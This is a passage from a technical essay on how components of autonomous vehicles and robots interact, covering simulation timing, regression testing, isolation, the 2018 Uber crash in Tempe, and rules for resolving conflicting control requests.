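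A similar problem arises inside a single car, where a wrong prediction may lead to a bad plan. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that looks for the cause of an accident by working backwards through the recorded messages between Apollo's components. In tests on 1,206 accidents in versions of Apollo with deliberately added errors, the program correctly identified the cause in 96 percent of the accidents that began with a prediction error and 86 percent of those that began with a planning error.

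Each of those accidents started with one known error. The program also analysed 110 accidents without added errors and identified 264 causes in 103 of the recordings, or between two and three per accident. In one, Apollo failed to predict another vehicle's path, so it overtook a third vehicle at a junction. When the prediction became correct, Apollo decided to give way, but the other vehicle was less than 14 metres away and Apollo was driving at 39 km/h. Even with the causes listed, an engineer still has to decide whether to repair the prediction model or make the planner more cautious.

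### Simulations that wait for the computer

A simulator can reveal only the interactions that its physics includes. Driving simulators model roads and vehicles in detail, but usually leave out how warm the car's computer gets or whether a fan disturbs a microphone. Many also leave out computing time. In a synchronous simulation, the simulated world stops until the driving software has produced its next command, so commands are never late, however long the software takes to compute them.

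*Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system whose ten-billion-weight model shared one graphics processor with the simulator. Each second of simulated driving took about two seconds to compute. In a real car, the surroundings would have kept moving while the model computed. An on/off test in such a simulator, which pauses until the model finishes, would show no late commands in any of the four conditions, even if the real figure for I were 12 points.

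Researchers have developed several ways to put the missing time back.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every command by a fixed time | How much delay the car tolerates | What causes the delay, and how it varies |
| Repeat the last command while the model is still computing | The effect of the model's measured running time | Competition from other models, unless they ran during the measurement |
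| Simulate the processor as well | Delays from the simulated chip | Whatever the processor model simplifies |
| Run the software on the real computer | Actual timing and contention | Heat, unless the test is long and warm enough |

*SWIFT* (2026) uses the first method. Its simulated car scored 75.6 on a driving test with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at 1,000. At the longest delay, it successfully completed less than 1 percent of the routes. The time between decisions increased with the delay, and both contributed to the lower scores. The car in Weng and Yun's experiment failed almost completely at only 200 milliseconds, so the delay one system can tolerate does not reliably predict what another can.

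*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) uses the second method. If a simulation step lasts 50 milliseconds and the model takes 120, the car misses two decisions and keeps its old steering, throttle and brake settings for three steps. *MEbots* (2025) uses the third. It connects a simulated processor to a robot simulator and advances the simulation by however long the software would have taken to run on that processor.

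The fourth method, hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects the machine's real computer to a simulated world. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) argue that simulation alone can't fully reproduce variations in timing. They ran driving software on a small Jetson computer and deliberately dropped some of the camera images. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
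|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

An engineer could use an on/off test to measure how many images arrive too late when another model is running, then use such a table to estimate the effect on each manoeuvre. The estimate would be rough, because contention tends to delay several images in a row. At ten images a second, ten consecutive losses leave the car without a new image for a full second, while ten scattered losses leave ten much shorter gaps.

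Yuan and Kurdahi dropped the images deliberately instead of creating the load that would delay them. A racing team came closer to testing contention directly. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes how the team ran its complete software under realistic loads on a test bench with the same computer as its car, and tried different ways of dividing the processor among the programs. A team could measure an interaction between two models by running the four on/off conditions on such a bench.

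*Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that Apollo drove safely in three simulated scenarios on an ordinary computer without real-time support, and leaves real-time performance for later hardware tests.

### After the next update

Passing a test applies only to the model versions that were tested. If each of 28 models gets a new version once a month, the machine changes almost every day. Testing each model alone before its release would not be enough, because improving one model can make another perform worse. In the two-camera system, a better disparity model made pedestrian detection worse.

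Developers can repeat the tests automatically whenever they change the software, a practice called continuous integration. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing team's system that can run driving scenarios this way. The system can delay sensor data or alter any component's output, and it runs up to three times faster than real time. At DoppelTest's average of 47 seconds per scenario, 1,000 scenarios would take about 13 hours, or less than an hour if 20 could run at once.

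Replaying recorded inputs to one component is faster still. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted tests for a planner from recordings of whole-system tests. These reproduced the same 658 collision failures in 44 to 78 percent less time, which helps a developer study a known failure. But recorded inputs don't change when a new planner drives differently, so a replay can't show how other components or other cars would respond to it.

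A new version may also pass all the old scenarios and fail somewhere else, because the search shaped those scenarios around the old version's mistakes. To look for new failures, the team has to run the search again, which took about 12 hours for EVITA on one map. When a change comes from outside, such as an update to another company's cars, the team may not have the software it needs for the test.

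## Preventing and resolving interactions by design

Lists, searches and tests can find particular interactions, but a team that keeps releasing new models will always miss some. It therefore also needs a system designed to handle interactions nobody has found. Kästner and colleagues consider this kind of design likely the most powerful strategy against feature interactions. Engineers can isolate components so that they can't affect each other, or write a resolution rule, which sets in advance what the system does when components make incompatible requests.

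One of their examples is WordPress, website software that people extend with plugins. One plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" in a blog post with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the last two characters of "[:weather:]", and the weather plugin no longer recognises the text. An engineer who knows about both can make the smiley plugin run last. But there are far too many plugins to check every combination, so WordPress also limits many of them to one part of the page, such as the post or the links at the top.

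### Isolation and its price

Isolation can take several forms in an autonomous machine, and none of them prevents every kind of interaction.

| Form | What it prevents | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computers | Competition for processors and memory | Money, weight, electricity | Shared battery, heat, physical effects |
| Reserved processor time | One component using up another's time | Idle capacity | Competition for memory |
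| Restricted messages | Hidden changes to another component's data | Useful information | Messages with misleading content |

In the delivery robot from the resource example, running the speech assistant on a second computer would stop the assistant from delaying the obstacle map. If the second computer raised the robot's power use from 220 to 240 watts, the battery would last 4.6 hours instead of 5. The assistant's graphics processor would still warm the food unless somebody also moved the processor away from the cargo box.

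Android isolates apps from each other. They mostly can't read each other's files or screens, and they communicate through channels that the operating system controls and can block. Kästner and colleagues point out that learned components are already isolated in this sense, because they normally exchange only a few kinds of output. But components can still interact harmfully through those outputs. In the two-camera system, the disparity model passed on only its estimates, and a better version of it still made pedestrian detection worse.

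Stricter isolation also prevents useful cooperation. A speed controller that doesn't know the planned steering angle can't slow down for a bend.

### The brakes that Uber's software switched off

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Volvo's automatic emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving.

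Early reports gave only a vague reason. Fortune (2018) quoted Uber's explanation to investigators that it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is more specific. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible for two reasons:

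- Their radars used the same frequencies, so the systems were likely to misinterpret signals.
- The brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems told it to brake.

The companies therefore knew about the interaction and handled it by isolating the systems in the crudest way, turning one of them off.

The next table compares what Uber's system did with what Volvo's would have done, according to a simulation by Volvo.

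| Time before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Warns the driver at 2.5 s |
| 1.4 s | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 s | Recognises the danger, but holds back braking for one second | |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |

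Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system was also designed not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was driving at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a standard XC90 and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

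The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, as she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed.

A second interaction took place inside Uber's software. The classifier kept changing Herzberg's classification, and each time the path predictor discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The predictor worked only if an object's classification stayed the same. Uber later changed it to keep the earlier positions.

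When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on alongside its own system. To make this possible, Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances.

### Rules for conflicting requests

The simplest resolution rule is a fixed order of priority. It is quick and predictable, but the component with lower priority gets nothing, and engineers must rank every new component. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists open questions about priority in telephone networks, including what to do when two controllers are equally critical or have incomparable goals.

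Averaging gives every component some influence. This can work for two target temperatures, but it is dangerous if one component steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and another steers 10 degrees right, because the average is straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

*Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) proposes a separate rule for resolving conflicts over each variable that components control. The paper examines 24 car features, which form 276 pairs, but finds only six variables that more than one feature changes, so six rules are enough.

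| Variable | Whose requests come first | Rule for requests of equal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver, then safety features, then others | Lowest |
| Steering | Driver, then all features | Average |
| Brake pressure | Safety features, then driver, then others | Highest, or the average of the safety requests if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | No order | Show each in turn, strongest first |
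| Warning sound | No order | Most urgent |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality, then temperature | Highest |

A new feature that changes acceleration needs no new rule. Its developers only have to say whether its requests concern safety.

Bocovich and Atlee proved that, under certain conditions, each variable gets a single value or an orderly series of values, but they didn't prove that those values are safe. Their case study tested whether engineers could express such rules in a particular logical language, and they state that the rules didn't have to be right for real cars for this purpose.

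The rules in the table may conflict with each other, because the driver has priority for acceleration but safety features have priority for brake pressure. If the driver presses the accelerator while a safety feature brakes, the car may receive commands to accelerate and brake at once. Bocovich and Atlee acknowledge that their rules do not account for dependencies between variables.

Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, let one rule use another's result. Their speed rule receives the planned steering angle and limits the car's sideways acceleration to 1.176 metres per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, this allows a speed of

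√(1.176 × 100) = 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h

### Three speed requests

Suppose a car is driving at 90 km/h when a slower car moves in front of it. Cruise control requests the driver's chosen speed of 100 km/h, speed-limit control requests 90, and distance control requests 80 to match the car ahead.

| Rule | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control has priority | 100 km/h | Breaks the speed limit and approaches the car ahead at 20 km/h |
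| Average | 90 km/h | Approaches the car ahead at 10 km/h |
| Lowest request | 80 km/h | Keeps its distance |

With the average, a gap of 20 metres would close in about seven seconds. The lowest request satisfies both safety features, and cruise control gets as close to its target as they allow.

Zibaeenejad and colleagues tested this kind of rule in a driving simulator with 15 features. They found that the form of a feature's request matters. When speed-limit control sent 90 km/h as a target, the car's speed repeatedly rose above the limit and fell back, but it stayed much steadier when the same value was sent as an upper limit. The researchers wrote the features themselves, and they show how the car drove in selected scenarios but don't measure how often the rules failed.

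The speed rule relies on the assumption that a smaller acceleration is more likely to be safe. This is usually true, but not on a railway crossing, for example when a car is moving across the tracks at 20 km/h and a train will arrive in eight seconds.

| Component | Request |
|---|---|
| Obstacle detector, which has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock | 0 km/h |
| Speed-limit control | At most 30 km/h |
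| Crossing monitor | At least 20 km/h |

The lowest request is zero, so the car stops on the tracks. If it had 12 metres left to clear them, it would have needed only about two seconds at its current speed. Under this rule, no component can keep the car moving once another requests a stop. Marking the crossing monitor's request as an emergency may not help, because the obstacle detector may also report an emergency, and the lower value would then apply again.

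A good design would keep the car from entering the crossing until there is enough room on the other side. Engineers could also add a rule for crossings that makes leaving the tracks more important than avoiding an obstacle that may not be real. But then they would have to list every place where stopping is dangerous, which the default rule was meant to avoid.

Another default is to ask a person. Android does this when several apps can play the same video. Waymo's cars did it at traffic lights that had gone dark in San Francisco, but this stopped working well when too many cars asked at once.

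### Weakening requirements while the machine runs

Sometimes both components have important requirements, and neither should be dropped entirely. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that temporarily relaxes one or both requirements by as little as possible.

They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to linear temporal logic. For example,

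□[0,2] (altitude > 5)

means that a drone must stay above 5 metres for the next two seconds. The logic also provides a score called robustness, which here is the smallest margin during that time. If the drone is at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres, the robustness is 3 − 5 = −2, so the drone violates the requirement by 2 metres.

In one test, a drone was delivering a donated organ. A landing component required it to land when the battery fell below 40 percent, while a delivery component required it to fly fast enough to arrive on time. Engineers had decided that the landing threshold could drop to 20 percent if necessary, but the delivery requirement could not change.

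Suppose the battery is at 38 percent, the hospital is six minutes away and the drone uses 2 percentage points a minute. It will arrive with

38 − 6 × 2 = 26 percent

so the method lowers the landing threshold from 40 to 26 percent, and the drone can complete its delivery. If the hospital were ten minutes away, the drone would arrive with 18 percent, which is below the lowest permitted threshold. The method would then find no compromise and would fall back on carrying out one component's request.

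Chu and colleagues simulated 25 random scenarios with the organ drone and 25 with a surveillance drone that had to avoid both a pursuing drone and the boundary of its permitted area. In both cases, average robustness was higher than with a fixed priority. They had also expected a stronger guarantee that each component would meet its minimum requirement, but the tests did not support this. The surveillance drone sometimes got into positions where it could no longer avoid crossing the boundary. Its worst robustness for the boundary requirement was −22.3, compared with −46.3 with a fixed priority.

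Finding a compromise took 0.28 seconds on average. This was fast enough for the drone, which chose a new command every half second, but a car at 54 km/h moves 4.2 metres in 0.28 seconds. Chu and colleagues recommend giving priority to critical functions such as emergency braking, which cannot acceptably be weakened even slightly. They tested only pairs of components, and the method needs a model that predicts how the drone and its surroundings will respond.

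*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) argues that conflicts between specifications are unavoidable in safety-critical robots and that a controller should find a principled compromise instead of freezing.

### Contracts and explanations

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component takes for granted and what it promises in return. If A is the assumption and G the guarantee, the component has to ensure that

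A ⇒ G

which means that G is true whenever A is true. If one component supplies another, the first one's guarantee must also imply the second one's assumption:

G₁ ⇒ A₂

In the earlier memory-budget example, a task could finish within 60 milliseconds as long as the language model read at most 4 GB in the meantime. The task's contract would list the 4 GB limit as an assumption and the 60-millisecond finish as a guarantee. If a new version of the language model reads 6 GB, it breaks the task's assumption, and an engineer can see this from the two components' contracts before running them together.

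Contracts work well for such quantities, but they are harder to write for the content of a learned model's output, because no one can guarantee that a pedestrian detector will find every pedestrian.

Engineers usually fix contracts during development. Reinecke and Schupp (2026), in *Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction*, propose using them to let components negotiate while the system runs. In their first example, one wind turbine stands behind another, which takes away 30 percent of the wind speed. With a wind speed of 8 and an efficiency of 0.85, the rear turbine produces

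8 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.85 = 4.76

units of energy, but its target is at least 6. The negotiation has five steps:

1. The rear turbine's controller detects that it can't meet its target.
2. It identifies the assumption responsible, which is the 30 percent loss of wind.
3. It calculates which values would be acceptable. Here, the loss must be no more than 11.8 percent.
4. It sends this range to the front turbine's controller as an explanation.
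5. The front turbine's controller either finds a setting that satisfies both turbines or refuses.

Reinecke and Schupp tested the method on a chain of three components. A household has three appliances that use 2, 3 and 1.5 units, and it must keep at least two of them on. A controller sets the production goal for a turbine, and supply and demand may each differ from this goal by up to one unit.

| Wind speed | Highest goal the turbine can meet | Result |
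|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.1 | The controller lowers the goal from 6.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.55 | The household also switches off one appliance |
| 1 | 1.85 | The household refuses, because any two appliances use too much |

No central program had to know how all three components worked. In a chain, the exchange always ends, either with a solution or with proof that there is none. In a network with branches, a change that helps one component may harm another, and in a loop the messages could circulate forever. Reinecke and Schupp do not solve either problem. Their method also requires each component to have an exact model of how its neighbours' choices affect its own target, which learned components rarely have.

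Such messages might help machines from different companies. In the reported standoff in Austin, the Tesla Cybercab could have told the Waymo behind it how much room it needed to back up. But both companies would first have to agree on a common format and let their cars act on a competitor's requests.

### Learning how to combine the components

Engineers can also train a model to combine the outputs of other models, which is called learned fusion. Kästner and colleagues suggest a smart thermostat that learns how the devices in a home affect one another and coordinates them. They also describe the captioning system's reranker as a learned resolution rule. It could learn, for example, to rank sentences that mention a person lower, because the language model sometimes adds people who aren't in the picture.

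The great advantage is that nobody has to specify each conflict. Suppose a camera's distance estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 metre and a radar's have 2 metres. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best combination gives the camera a weight of 0.8 and the radar 0.2. A fusion model can learn these weights from examples, and the combined error is

√(0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 2²) = 0.89 m

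This is better than either sensor alone. But suppose the examples all came from daytime, and the camera's error rises to 3 metres at night. With the same weights, the combined error is

√(0.8² × 3² + 0.2² × 2²) = 2.43 m

which is worse than using only the radar. If the training data had included enough nights, the model could have learned to rely more on the radar after dark. Serious conflicts between components are rare, though, so there may be few examples to learn from.

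The fusion model is also one more component without a specification, and its developers may have to retrain it whenever one of the others changes. A learned combiner can make up for other components' mistakes, but it can also be the largest source of error. In the captioning system, correcting the reranker improved the captions more than correcting either of the other models. For safety-critical decisions, engineers could set fixed limits on the combiner, such as a rule that it can't cancel an emergency braking command.

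### Using a single model

The most radical option is an end-to-end model, which turns raw sensor data directly into commands. People divide ordinary software into parts because nobody can keep track of a whole large program, but Kästner and colleagues note that learning algorithms don't have this limit. Developers divide learned systems mainly to build in knowledge about the task and to reuse existing models.

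A single model removes the interfaces between components, where many problems with passed outputs arise. If developers train it on the final driving commands, they can't mistake a better disparity score for better driving. However, they can no longer replace only the pedestrian detector, and any retraining may change the car's behaviour in unrelated situations. Accidents also become harder to trace because there are no messages between components to examine.

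Using one end-to-end model leaves the other channels of interaction open. The model can still respond too late if it shares memory with a speech assistant. Even the parts of a single robot model can delay each other. In one case, the part that computes movements had to queue behind the part that interprets images. Cavaleri and colleagues warn that tests with one automated car miss what happens among several, and this applies just as much to a car with one model as to a car with 28.

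Using a single model for all of Uber's driving would not have solved the problem with the Volvo's brakes either. Uber's radar would still have used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module would still have had no rule for handling two commands.
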